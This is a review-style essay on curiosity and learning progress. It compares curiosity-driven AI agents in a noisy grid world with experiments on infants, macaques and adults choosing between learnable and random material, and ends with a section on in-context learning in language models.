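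Of these experiments, the one in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) comes closest to offering a choice between learnable and random material. The world is a square grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 dots, and neighbouring cells have related patterns. Cells in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border, moves one cell at a time, and has to predict each cell's pattern from its position.

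Their own method starts from the idea that the agent should be rewarded for improving on everything it has seen, not just its latest observation. To calculate this directly, the agent would have to retest itself on its whole history after every step. But most of the terms cancel when the improvements are added up. If the error on one pattern falls from 7 to 5, then to 4, and finally to 1, the improvements total 6, which is the first error minus the last. So an observation's total contribution is the error when the agent sees it minus the error that remains at the end of training.

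The agent cannot know that final error in advance. A separate network, the critic, estimates it by learning how much error usually remains in each cell just after a training step. The reward is then

reward = present error − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

If the critic always output zero, this would be the ordinary reward for error. If the error after a single training step replaced the critic's estimate, it would be a reward for one-step improvement. The experiment compared these versions with several others, in five runs of 35,000 steps each. An agent that used the true noise level instead of an estimate served as a benchmark.

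| What the agent receives reward for | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half | Final error on learnable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| One-step improvement | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, from the dots | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, from the position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
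| Error minus critic's estimate (separate estimate for each cell) | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| Error minus critic's estimate (neural network) | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |

The agent that sought prediction error moved into the noisy half and stayed there. Its final error on the learnable patterns was no lower than an untrained predictor's. By contrast, the neural critic detected the noise early. Its average estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value after about 400 steps, long before the predictor had learned the other half.

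Random network distillation produced different behaviour depending on its input, even though the algorithm and the world were the same. When it received the dots, every visit to the noisy half looked new, and the agent hardly ever left. When it received the position, noisy cells became familiar as quickly as learnable ones, and the agent divided its time almost evenly between the two halves. Whether a novelty-seeking agent gets stuck therefore depends on what it treats as new.

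One-step improvement did worse than random movement, although it is a measure of learning progress. A training step on a random pattern reduces the error on that pattern but not on the next one, just as learning the result of one fair coin toss doesn't help predict the next. This false progress kept the agent in the noisy half of the grid for about two thirds of the final steps.

Time in the learnable half is also a poor measure of how much an agent learned. The agent with a separate estimate for each cell spent only 32% of its final steps there but ended with a smaller error than either version of random network distillation. The agent that sought out rarely visited cells spent 58.7% of its final steps there and ended with more than twice the error of the agent that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its poor result to the time it wasted on noise, but the random agent spent even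 more of its final steps on noise, so this explanation must be incomplete. The order of the visits may also have mattered.

The grid makes the critic's task fairly easy because noise is always in the same places. Position works as a label, like the colours of Schmidhuber's boxes, and the critic can apply what it learns about one cell to others in the same column. The authors have not yet tested the method in more complex environments. They also note that random movement does unusually well here because no walls separate the start from the learnable half.

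### Other reasons to avoid noise

In these experiments, agents that sought surprise or novelty moved towards the noise or divided their time between noise and learnable material. This makes it hard to explain a preference for learnable material as a simple taste for surprise or novelty.

The exception is a viewer who can't tell one frame of static from another. The television soon looks familiar to this viewer, while each new poster still looks different, so the viewer would prefer the posters for their novelty alone. An experimenter can reduce this risk by making the random and structured material look alike, as with the two programs that print strings of the letters K, M, R and T.

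An agent that avoids noise is not necessarily driven by learning progress. It may instead ignore whatever it cannot affect, value only places that take many steps to reach, or have predictors that have stopped disagreeing. Other tests can distinguish some of these explanations. An agent that ignores what it cannot affect should also lose interest in structured material that it can only watch. An agent that values the amount of error it could still remove should stay with hard material even when it is improving slowly, while one that follows its rate of progress should leave for something it can learn faster.

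A learner that chooses random material may still be following its learning progress but measuring it badly. The agent rewarded for one-step improvement, for example, spent most of its final steps on noise.

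## Do infants prefer what they can learn?

Infants seem to attend longer to what they can learn, but the most direct evidence comes from two small experiments with spoken words. Infants can't report what interests them, so researchers usually measure how long they look at something before turning away. The best-known result of this work is the intermediate-complexity effect, or Goldilocks effect, in which attention lasts longest for events that are neither very predictable nor very surprising. Following learning progress could produce this effect, but so could other ways of directing attention.

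### The intermediate-complexity effect

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven or eight months animations, each of a patterned box that opened and closed every two seconds. The first time a box opened, it contained an object, such as a toy fire truck. After that, the object appeared with a fixed probability. There were 42 boxes, two for each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, each with its own pattern and object. An animation ended when the infant looked away for a full second, or after 60 seconds.

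Kidd and colleagues calculated how surprising each event was using an idealised learner that counts past events, similar to the one used for the strings of letters. If the object has been in the box ten times out of ten, the learner's probability that it will be there again is 11/12. Seeing the object again then carries 0.13 bits of surprise, and an empty box carries 3.58 bits. Most earlier studies had compared average looking times, but Kidd and colleagues tested whether the surprise of a particular event predicted that the infant would look away at that moment.

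Infants' probability of looking away followed a U-shaped curve. It was highest for very predictable and very surprising events, and lowest for events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, which have a probability of about 42%. The effect was small. Infants were about 5% more likely to look away from an event one standard deviation above or below average surprise than from an event of average surprise, and about 23% more likely at two standard deviations.

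A second experiment, with 30 infants, produced a larger effect. Objects popped up one at a time from behind three boxes. The researchers calculated surprise both from how often each object had appeared and from which object tended to follow which.

They later used the same method with sounds (*The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, 2014). A box repeatedly opened to reveal the same toy, and each opening came with one of three sounds, such as a flute note or a train whistle, so only the sounds varied in predictability. Cubit, Canale and colleagues tested children aged three to six with objects that popped out of four windows (*Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children*, 2021). Wu, Blanchard and colleagues showed similar displays to five rhesus macaques, which received a little water every 1.5 seconds regardless of where they looked (*Macaques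 preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, 2022).

The numbers in this table are the factors by which the chance of looking away rises one standard deviation from average surprise, leaving aside any overall tilt of the curve:

| Study | Subjects | Surprise from how often each event occurred | Surprise from which event followed which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd and colleagues, one box | 42 infants | 1.05 | not reported |
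| Kidd and colleagues, three boxes | 30 infants | 1.31 | 1.43 |
| Kidd and colleagues, sounds | 34 infants | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.15 |
| Cubit and colleagues | 72 children | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 macaques | U-shape (no comparable figure) | no U-shape after controls |

The pattern recurs, but the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The one-box result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049) in an analysis that did not allow for differences between infants, although a later analysis also found the U-shape within individual infants. Calculating surprise in two ways gives the hypothesis two chances to succeed, and the calculation that worked was not always the same. With sounds, the U-shape was reliable only when surprise was based on the order of events, while with macaques it was reliable only when surprise was based on how often events occurred.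 Wu and colleagues suggest that the macaques' earlier training had taught them to track frequencies. Kidd is an author of all these studies, so the follow-ups are not independent replications.

The analyses also leave out many of the times infants lost interest. In the study with sounds, the researchers discarded 40.9% of trials because the infant watched fewer than four events, too few to form an expectation. Dropping only trials with fewer than three events gave a similar result. Even so, infants often looked away before there were enough events for the model to estimate well what they expected.

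### Why a U-shape is not enough

Learning progress could produce the U-shape because a very predictable event teaches the infant almost nothing, and a very surprising one may be a sign that the sequence can't be learned. Limited processing capacity could also produce it, because an event that carries a lot of information takes more effort to encode, and infants might turn away to avoid that effort even if they could learn from the event. Kidd and colleagues also consider a more automatic filter, which discards events so surprising that they might be errors of perception. Or infants may have a fixed taste for moderate stimulation, as Berlyne's work suggests.

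A box that contains its object at random half the time would help to distinguish these explanations. Its events settle at about 1 bit of surprise each, close to the level at which infants were least likely to look away, but after a few dozen openings there is almost nothing left to learn about it. An infant that prefers moderate surprise should keep watching, while one whose attention depends on learning progress should look away. Kidd and colleagues showed infants such boxes, but they pooled the events from all the boxes in their analysis, so the U-shape does not show whether infants kept watching these boxes or looked away.

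The very surprising events don't show how infants respond to noise either. With two possible outcomes, an event carries more than 3 bits only if the model gave the other outcome a probability above 7/8. The right-hand side of the U therefore consists of exceptions to a regularity, such as an empty box after ten fire trucks, not random sequences.

Kidd and colleagues tested whether infants' attention depended on how uncertain the model still was about the probabilities, which is closer to how much an infant could still learn. The model's uncertainty had no significant effect in either experiment. However, it depends largely on how many events the infant has seen, and the analysis had removed the average effect of time, so the analysis could easily have missed an effect of learning.

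Comparing children of different ages can also help test the explanations, because older and more able children should tolerate more surprise if limited capacity determines the peak. Cubit and colleagues split their sample at the median age, and separately by scores on three tests of attention and processing speed. They found no significant differences between the curves, which they interpret as evidence for an automatic, low-level mechanism. But with only 36 children in each age group and such a small effect, the study could have missed a moderate shift. It also didn't measure what the children learned.

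### Surprise against information gain

A more direct approach is to calculate both surprise and information gain for every event and see which better predicts how long infants look. Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020) did this in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*. They showed eight-month-olds a shape in the middle of a screen, which then disappeared and came back in one of four places. Each sequence repeated this up to 15 times. In some sequences the shape always came back in the same place, and in others it did so 80% or 60% of the time. If the infant looked away for more than a second, the next sequence began.

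An idealised learner starts by giving each place a probability of 25%. If the shape first comes back at the top left, the learner raises the probability of that place to 40% and lowers the others to 20%. Information gain here is the size of the change in its predictions after the event, and not an average over possible events as in the earlier formula:

information gain = sum over the four places of *p*′ log₂ (*p*′ / *p*)

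where *p* is the probability of a place before the event and *p*′ its probability afterwards. The same counting rule gives the values for some later events:

| What the learner has seen | Where the shape comes back next | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any place | 2.00 | 0.078 |
| 8 trials, all top left | Top left | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| 8 trials, all top left | Another place | 3.58 | 0.038 |
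| 8 trials, 2 in each place | Any place | 2.00 | 0.012 |
| 80 trials, 20 in each place | Any place | 2.00 | 0.0003 |

In the first, fourth and fifth rows, surprise stays at 2 bits while information gain falls towards zero, so only an infant that follows information gain should get bored. The exception to a regularity in the third row is the most surprising event in the table, but it provides only half as much information as the first trial.

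In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) report that information gain was the strongest predictor of looking in the 2020 experiment. Infants looked longer at informative events and tended to look away once there was little left to learn. Surprise and predictability also predicted looking, but less strongly.

This supports learning progress more directly than the U-shape does, but not conclusively. De Boer and colleagues describe an analysis in which surprise can make infants look longer or shorter, but they mention no U-shaped effect of surprise. A preference for moderate surprise might therefore explain some of what the analysis attributes to information gain. Every sequence also had a most likely place that an infant could discover, even the 60% sequences, which were mostly noise (a learner who knew the probabilities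 would still face 1.6 bits of uncertainty per trial, out of a maximum of 2). The experiment shows that infants look away when they have little more to learn, but it doesn't show how they respond to a sequence with no pattern.

Infants may also learn when information is likely to arrive. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* (2023) showed infants sequences in which the first few events were always the most informative, and found that the infants came to give later events less weight. An infant that has learned this could look away at the right time without tracking its own progress, just as Schmidhuber's agent could use the colour of the boxes.

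De Boer and colleagues followed up on infants from the 2020 experiment and a later one with the same task. Of the 90 infants, 60 provided usable data at eight months and completed an intelligence test at three and a half years. Later IQ was related to how strongly an infant's looking had depended on information gain. This suggests that the measure captures a lasting difference between children, though not necessarily one in curiosity. The researchers departed from their preregistered plan in three ways, including how they measured looking, so the link needs to be replicated.

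### Words with and without a learnable pattern

Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011), in *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain'*, compared material infants can learn with material they can't. They played Russian words to 30 infants aged about 17 months from mainly English-speaking homes. The feminine words took the endings *-oj* and *-u*, and the masculine words took *-ya* and *-yem*. Someone who has learned this pattern and hears *polkoj* can expect *polku* but not *polkya*.

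Half of the infants heard a version with extra clues. Some feminine stems ended in *k* and some masculine ones in *tel*, which made it easier to sort the words into two groups. The other version had the same pattern of endings without these clues, and earlier experiments had found that neither infants nor adults can learn the pattern that way. Each infant heard words while looking at a checkerboard, and a trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. The session ended when total looking time over four trials fell below half its total in the first four.

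In a second experiment with 30 other infants, the learnable version swapped the masculine and feminine endings. The unlearnable version mixed these words with the original Russian ones, so any stem could take any of the four endings.

| Experiment | What the infants heard | Trials before losing interest | Total looking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russian words with clues | 22.9 | 150 |
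| 1 | Russian words without clues | 14.9 | 84 |
| 2 | Words with swapped endings | 20.5 | 115 |
| 2 | Both sets mixed together | 13.6 | 64 |

In both experiments, infants stayed with the learnable words for nearly 80% longer than with the unlearnable ones. This is hard to explain if infants just look until they have taken everything in, because they should then have stayed longer with the unlearnable words.

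Other explanations fit one experiment better than the other. In the first, infants may have liked the repeated *k* and *tel* sounds. The second experiment makes this unlikely, because the mixed set contained the same sounds. But the mixed set also had twice as many words, which may have exceeded infants' limited capacity. That can't explain the first experiment, where both versions had 20 words. Learnability is the simplest explanation that covers both experiments.

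The samples were small, however, with 15 infants in each group. The researchers excluded 23 infants from the second experiment for crying or fussiness, 10 from the learnable condition and 13 from the other, compared with only five from the first experiment. The researchers suspect that the speaker pronounced the ungrammatical words less fluently.

Gerken and colleagues propose that infants have an implicit sense of their own progress. In an earlier study with the same kind of words, infants first showed signs of learning the pattern after about 150 seconds, about as long as the average infant listened to the learnable words in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that small discoveries kept infants interested before they had found the pattern, because looking time rose from one trial to the next more often with learnable words. Over the first eight trials, it rose an average of 3.47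 times with learnable words and 3.0 times with unlearnable ones.

These rises are weak evidence of discoveries. Eight trials give seven changes in looking time, and if looking times varied at random with no trend, an average of 3.5 of those changes would be rises. The infants who heard learnable words averaged almost exactly that many. Their difference from the other infants may only mean that their interest faded more slowly. The experiments also didn't test whether the infants who listened longest learned the most, which would be a more direct sign that progress kept them listening.

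### From looking to choosing

Looking time is an indirect measure of interest. *The Cascading Development of Visual Attention in Infancy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, emphasises that looking has many causes, including changes in the visual system and in motor control. An infant may also look because something is confusing, or because the infant hasn't yet turned away. Gerken's experiments used looking at a checkerboard as a measure of listening to words.

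Longer looking doesn't always lead to action either. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which children and monkeys looked longer at an unexpected event but did not then search in the right place. Other studies found that infants explored an object more after it had behaved surprisingly. A choice between two activities therefore provides evidence not available from looking alone.

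In *The 'Goldilocks Effect' in Preschoolers' Attention to Spoken Language*, Foushee, Xu and Srinivasan let children aged two and a half to six and a half choose which of two speakers to listen to. The speakers took turns telling the story of a picture book, one in simpler words than the other, and both introduced rare words. The children learned more of these from the simpler speaker. Older children and those with larger vocabularies were more likely to choose that speaker, although one might expect them to want more complex speech. The researchers conclude that these children recognised which speech was easier to learn from. But they may also have preferred the simpler speaker because the story was easier to follow.

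Iki and colleagues let adult Japanese macaques press one of two buttons on a touchscreen, after which a puppet popped up twice from behind a hedge. The animals received no food or other reward. In one experiment, one button made the puppet appear in almost the same place every time, and the other made it appear around a place that shifted after every five presses. Another experiment paired the shifting button with one that made the puppet appear at random across the screen. In separate sessions, the buttons produced only bell tones, which showed how often each animal would choose a button for its colour or position alone.

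When the macaques chose between the intermediate and predictable buttons, they picked the intermediate one 47.5% of the time with only the tones and 57.1% with the puppet. When the alternative was the random button, the figure rose from 46.4% to 59.9%. They also returned to the intermediate button about twice as fast as to the predictable one and three times as fast as to the random one. But only eight animals took part often enough to be counted in the first experiment, and five in the second. In the puppet sessions alone, their choices did not differ reliably from an even split.

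The macaques' choices fit a preference for learning progress, since the intermediate button always gave them a new place to learn and the random one never did. But the intermediate button was also moderately variable, and the animals may have chosen it for that variability alone. Their preference did not change detectably between the first and last five free choices, although a learner should need some experience to discover which button is random. An additional button could help separate these explanations by making the puppet appear all over the screen, as the random button does, but in a learnable order.

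## Do adults prefer what they can learn?

Adults tend to stay with activities they are improving at, but they don't reliably avoid what they can't learn. In one experiment, people who were trying to learn spent more time on an unlearnable activity than on any other. In another, people kept exploring a group of randomly connected images that contained no reward.

### An unlearnable family of monsters

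*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. In each round, participants saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether they were right. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, they chose freely among the families for 250 rounds. Everyone received $1, however well they guessed.

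In the easiest family, the monsters differed in only one feature, such as the size of a flame, and this feature determined the food. In a slightly harder family, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the random family, the game chose the food at random every time, so looking for a rule or memorising individual monsters didn't help.

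The researchers gave 186 of the participants no goal except to finish the 250 rounds. They asked the other 196 to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test.

| Family | Share of rounds, free to choose | Share of rounds, asked to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| One irrelevant feature | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hardest learnable | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random | 23.4% | 36.9% |

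The free group's share of rounds on the random family did not differ reliably from the 25% expected if people chose at random. The group asked to learn spent about 92 of its 250 rounds on the random family, where guessing was no better than chance. The instructions may explain some of this, because people who expect a test on all four families have a reason to keep working on the one they get wrong. But the free group had no test to prepare for, and it still spent about as much time on the random family as on the hardest learnable one.

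The 52 people in the free group who mastered all three learnable families preferred the two hardest options, one of which was the random family.

### Evidence for learning progress

Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices. In their main model, the attraction of a family is

attraction = *w*₁ × accuracy + *w*₂ × learning progress

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses in the person's last 15 rounds with the family. Learning progress is the difference between their accuracy in the first ten and the last nine of those rounds, regardless of whether accuracy rose or fell. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ describe how strongly each quantity influences the person. This model fitted better than models with only one of the two quantities for 71% of the people in the group asked to learn and 74% in the free group.

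Changes in accuracy help to predict what people choose, but this result doesn't show that most people seek progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the weight for learning progress averaged only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many participants must therefore have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to avoid families where their accuracy was changing.

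The measure also detects progress where there is none. A person who guesses at random will do better in some rounds than in others, and because the formula ignores the direction of the change, these chance differences don't cancel out and produce an average of about 14 percentage points of apparent progress. Ignoring direction can be useful, however, because a learner who is getting worse at something, perhaps through forgetting, may need to return to it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, defend this choice against a formula that counts only improvement, and call for experiments that can distinguish between the versions.

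Ten and colleagues also compared people whose choices depended mainly on learning progress with people who mainly sought low accuracy. After about 80 rounds, only those who sought low accuracy chose the random family increasingly often, much as an agent rewarded for error turns to the television once it has learned the posters. In the end, 64% of those who followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who sought low accuracy. The theory predicts these results, but the researchers sorted people into groups by the same choices they then compared, so the difference in time spent on the random family partly results from the sorting.

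*Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021) further analysed data from 159 people who had been free to choose. It compared 16 models that combined accuracy, uncertainty and the change in each. The model that most often fitted best included accuracy and both kinds of change. Models with a single motive could reproduce a preference for the easiest family, but not the best learners' tendency to spend more time on harder ones.

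### Staying with an activity and choosing the next

People may leave an activity for one reason and choose the next for another. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, studied these decisions separately. They had 55 students play a game in which three cartoon characters hid behind a long hedge. The students clicked where they expected a character to reappear, and could switch to another character at any time. Good guesses earned no reward. The game ended when one of the characters had hidden 35 times, which took 74 rounds on average.

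One character reappeared at widely scattered places around a centre that rarely moved. Another stayed close to its centre, but the centre moved often. The remaining character was intermediate in both respects. The researchers used an idealised learner to estimate what each student expected, and calculated

learning progress = previous error − latest error

When progress was one standard deviation higher, students were about 12% less likely to switch to another character. The novelty of the current character had no reliable effect on whether they left. Novelty had more effect on which character they chose next. Each standard deviation of novelty multiplied a character's odds of being chosen by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for each standard deviation of expected progress. The influence of novelty shrank as the game went on.

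The students' predictions improved for the other two characters but not for the widely scattered one, which they also liked least. This fits a preference for learnable material. But the scattered character still had a learnable centre, so the game had no purely random option.

The measure of progress compares only two guesses, so a lucky guess after a bad one counts as progress. A student who stayed after a near hit and left after a miss would produce a similar result without tracking learning at all. Poli and colleagues mention an earlier study in which adults chose among 64 games and reported how much they were improving. These reports did not predict which games they chose. The adults moved from easier to harder games and preferred new ones.

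### Progress before the first success

A person can also make progress while failing every time. Someone trying to open a combination lock gets closer to the solution with each wrong combination, provided they don't repeat any. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this latent learning progress in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

They tested the idea with 175 students who played alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, the student chose one of six potions to make, added ingredients in some order, and found out only whether the potion had worked. A potion took either two or four ingredients, which allowed 12 or 24 possible recipes. The researchers measured how far a student still was from the solution by

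untried share = 1 − (different recipes tried / possible recipes)

After six different failed attempts at a two-ingredient potion, the untried share is 50%, although the student's success rate is still zero. Once the student finds the recipe, the researchers set the share to zero, because there is nothing left to discover.

In a comparison of five models, the one that combined success rate with the untried share accounted for an estimated 63% of the students. Another 22% fitted a version that also allowed for a preference based on how the recipes were related. Only 12% fitted a model that used success rate and ordinary learning progress. Students generally favoured potions that they had not yet mastered but for which few recipes remained to try. Many stayed with one potion until they had solved it. (*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026)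 reports how language models choose potions.)

Every potion had a recipe, so the experiment doesn't show whether people avoid what they can't learn. It does suggest why they might not. Someone who suspects a rule behind the random monsters can test one possible rule after another. They learn something each time they reject a rule, even though their accuracy stays at 50%, and they may feel they are getting closer to an answer that doesn't exist.

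### Fifty random images

The clearest evidence that adults can be drawn to noise comes from *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three disks below each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and the task was to reach a goal five times. Six images formed a path to the goals, and two were traps whose only exit led back to the start of the path.

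The other 50 images formed a random region with no goal in it. On the fourth image of the path, one disk led to any of these 50 images with equal probability. From there, two disks led to another random image in the region. The remaining disk, always in the same position, led back to the path, so participants could reliably leave the region.

Participants knew about all three goals, but the path always led to the same one. The researchers set its value at 2 francs for 21 people, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. After the first success, people who had found 2 francs had good reason to look for something better, while those who had found 4 francs had none.

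During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps, but the share of time they spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second. In the four later searches, people who had found a smaller reward searched longer and spent more of their time in the region. The 2-franc group showed no sign of searching less from one attempt to the next. Some of the 4-franc group also kept exploring the region, although they had already found the best reward. These figures may understate how much people explored, because the researchers excluded four participants who took more than three times as many steps as their group's average.

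Failure to learn the way does not fully explain why participants kept exploring. At the end, the researchers gave them a sheet of images and asked them to draw the connections, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

To find out what drove the exploration, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four reinforcement-learning models, all of which learned from the francs. Three also received an intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain. Of these, only the model rewarded for information gain should stop being drawn to the random region. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial expectation of finding francs was set high.

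The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model described most people best, and the information gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 statistics of the participants' behaviour.

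Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish how people think. They regard the model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, as a summary of thousands of choices. They did not test the kind of measure Ten and colleagues used, which is based on participants' own success, but they expect their result to hold for any measure of progress that declines with experience.

### Why the results differ

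The prospect of a reward explains part of the difference. Players of the hedge and potion games had nothing to win, whereas most participants in the image experiment had reason to believe a better goal existed and might be somewhere they had not looked. The 2-franc group's longer searches fit this explanation. But it can't account for the people who had already found 4 francs, or for the free group in the monster game, who gained nothing by returning to the random family.

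People may also fail to recognise randomness. In the image experiment, the randomness at the entrance to the random region was easy to spot, because clicking the same disk twice would lead to different images 98% of the time. It was harder to be sure that none of the 50 images led to a better goal, and participants were not told in the instructions whether the network contained any randomness.

In the monster game, a person who guesses at random has a 15% chance of getting at least 10 of the first 15 answers right. About one participant in seven would therefore have started the free rounds with good reason to think that the random family followed a pattern. If they then failed in later rounds, they could still believe that there was a rule they hadn't found.

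The size of the random region probably mattered too. After 35 random jumps among 50 images, a participant would on average have seen only about half of them, and seeing them all would take about 225 jumps. The hedge game had only three characters, so their novelty wore off quickly. This may be why novelty lost influence in the hedge game but not in the image experiment.

The size of the random region alone could also explain why a novelty-seeking model fitted so well. An agent that always prefers the images it has seen least will tend to visit all of them equally often. Because 50 of the 58 non-goal images were in the random region, such an agent would spend about 86% of its time there. It would have much the same preference if the connections between those 50 images were fixed. The experiment did not include a learnable region of the same size, so it can't show whether the randomness or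 the large number of images attracted people. The poorer fit of the surprise model suggests that unpredictability itself was not the main attraction.

More time may not solve the problem. The 2-franc group explored as much in its last search as in earlier ones, and some players of the monster game turned to the random family only after playing for a while. But these experiments were all short, and people might lose interest over days or weeks.

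Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured progress. *The Curious U*, a comparison of theories about knowledge and curiosity, points out that the learning-progress theory doesn't specify a single mechanism. Ten and colleagues looked at changes in accuracy over 15 rounds, Poli and colleagues at the difference between two errors, and Molinaro and colleagues at the number of untried recipes. Their results support the general idea that progress matters, but each study tested a different hypothesis.

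### When novelty is worth pursuing

Seeking novelty is sometimes the best way to gain useful knowledge. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, start from the assumption that knowledge is valuable if it will help the learner respond correctly to things it meets in the future. The value of everything a learner knows is then the sum, over all those things, of

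probability of meeting the thing × probability of responding to it correctly

They call the probability of a correct response the learner's confidence. It rises with the number of past encounters *h*, quickly at first and then more slowly:

confidence = 1 − e^(−*γh*)

where *γ* describes how easy the thing is to learn. The learner should explore whatever adds most to the total value. If *p* is the probability of meeting the thing again, one more encounter adds approximately

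curiosity = *p* × *γ* × e^(−*γh*)

The result depends on how *p* is related to past experience. If anything could turn up next, regardless of how common it has been, *p* is the same for everything and curiosity is highest for things the learner has never met. If common things stay common, *p* rises with *h*. Something completely new is then unlikely to matter, something very familiar has little left to teach, and curiosity peaks in between. With *γ* = 0.5, and with each column scaled so that its highest value is 1, the formula gives:

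| Past encounters | Confidence | Curiosity if anything could turn up | Curiosity if common things stay common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who will normally be more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega. If that person is about to move to Kakamega for a job, the unfamiliar city becomes more interesting. They report that people's curiosity shifted in this way in their experiments, which varied the link between past and future.

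This analysis can make sense of the 2-franc group's exploration. They wanted goals they had never reached, so what they had already seen was a poor guide to what would be useful, and it was reasonable to try unfamiliar images. The analysis doesn't justify exploration by the 4-franc group, who needed only the path they knew.

For random material, *γ* is zero, so curiosity about it should be zero in any environment. But a learner has to estimate *γ* from experience, so the theory still allows some initial interest in random material.

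### Avoiding uncertainty to save effort

People sometimes turn away from uncertainty even when they could reduce it. In Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy, *Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty*, 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of cards. The cards came in two colours, and participants had to learn which deck on each table contained more of a given colour. In each round they chose between two tables and turned over one card. They earned money only for correct answers in a later test.

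Participants usually chose the table about which they were more uncertain. But when they knew very little about either table (a combined uncertainty above about 1.85 bits, out of a possible 2), they chose the one they knew more about. They made these cautious choices faster, and people more inclined to make them did no worse in the test. Abir and colleagues conclude that people avoid uncertainty in such cases to save limited memory and attention, with little or no harm to their learning.

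The experiment also provides evidence against a general taste for novelty, because participants did not favour the tables from which they had seen the fewest cards. If anything, they favoured tables from which they had seen more.

Participants' current uncertainty predicted their choices better than expected information gain did. Uncertainty is easier to judge, but it can mislead. If the two decks on a table were identical, a person could turn over hundreds of cards and still be unsure which deck had more of a colour, while learning almost nothing from each new card. Someone guided by uncertainty could keep returning to that table for the same reason that others returned to the random monsters.

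### How adults would do on a strict test

A learner passes a strict form of the test only if, as it gains experience, it comes to prefer structured unfamiliar material to random material. Adults do not always pass. In the monster game, which comes closest to this test, the free group showed no overall preference for the hardest learnable family over the random one, and the group that was trying to learn preferred the random one. Some individuals did behave as the theory predicts, but this is not visible in the group averages.

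So an experimenter who gives the test to another kind of learner can't assume that a curious human would pass it. To find out, they would have to give people the same test, with the same instructions, number of items and amount of time. Whether a learner that fails can still be curious is a separate question.

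## Can a language model make learning progress while it reads?

A language model can get better at predicting a text as it reads. It predicts one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. After release, the weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but the context, which is the text the model has received and written so far, grows. Any learning progress within the conversation must therefore consist of better predictions from a longer context.

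Language models can learn from examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a few words of an invented language with their plurals can form the plural of another word in the same way. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes two loops of learning, an idea it traces to the work on GPT-3, an early large language model. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over a wide range of tasks. In the inner loop, the model adapts to the examples in its prompt while the weights stay the same. A model that chooses what to read next in a conversation can learn only through the inner loop.

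### Reading progress from a curve

The usual measure is the model's loss, or its surprise at each token, which can be plotted against the token's position in the text. If the prompt contains one string after another from the ring of letters K, M, R and T, a good learner's loss falls from 2 bits per letter towards 1, whereas it stays at 2 on strings of random letters.

The level at which the curve should stop falling is the source's entropy rate, the average surprise per letter of someone who knows the rule. For a source in which each letter depends only on the previous one, it is

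entropy rate = −Σ *μᵢ* *aᵢⱼ* log₂ *aᵢⱼ*

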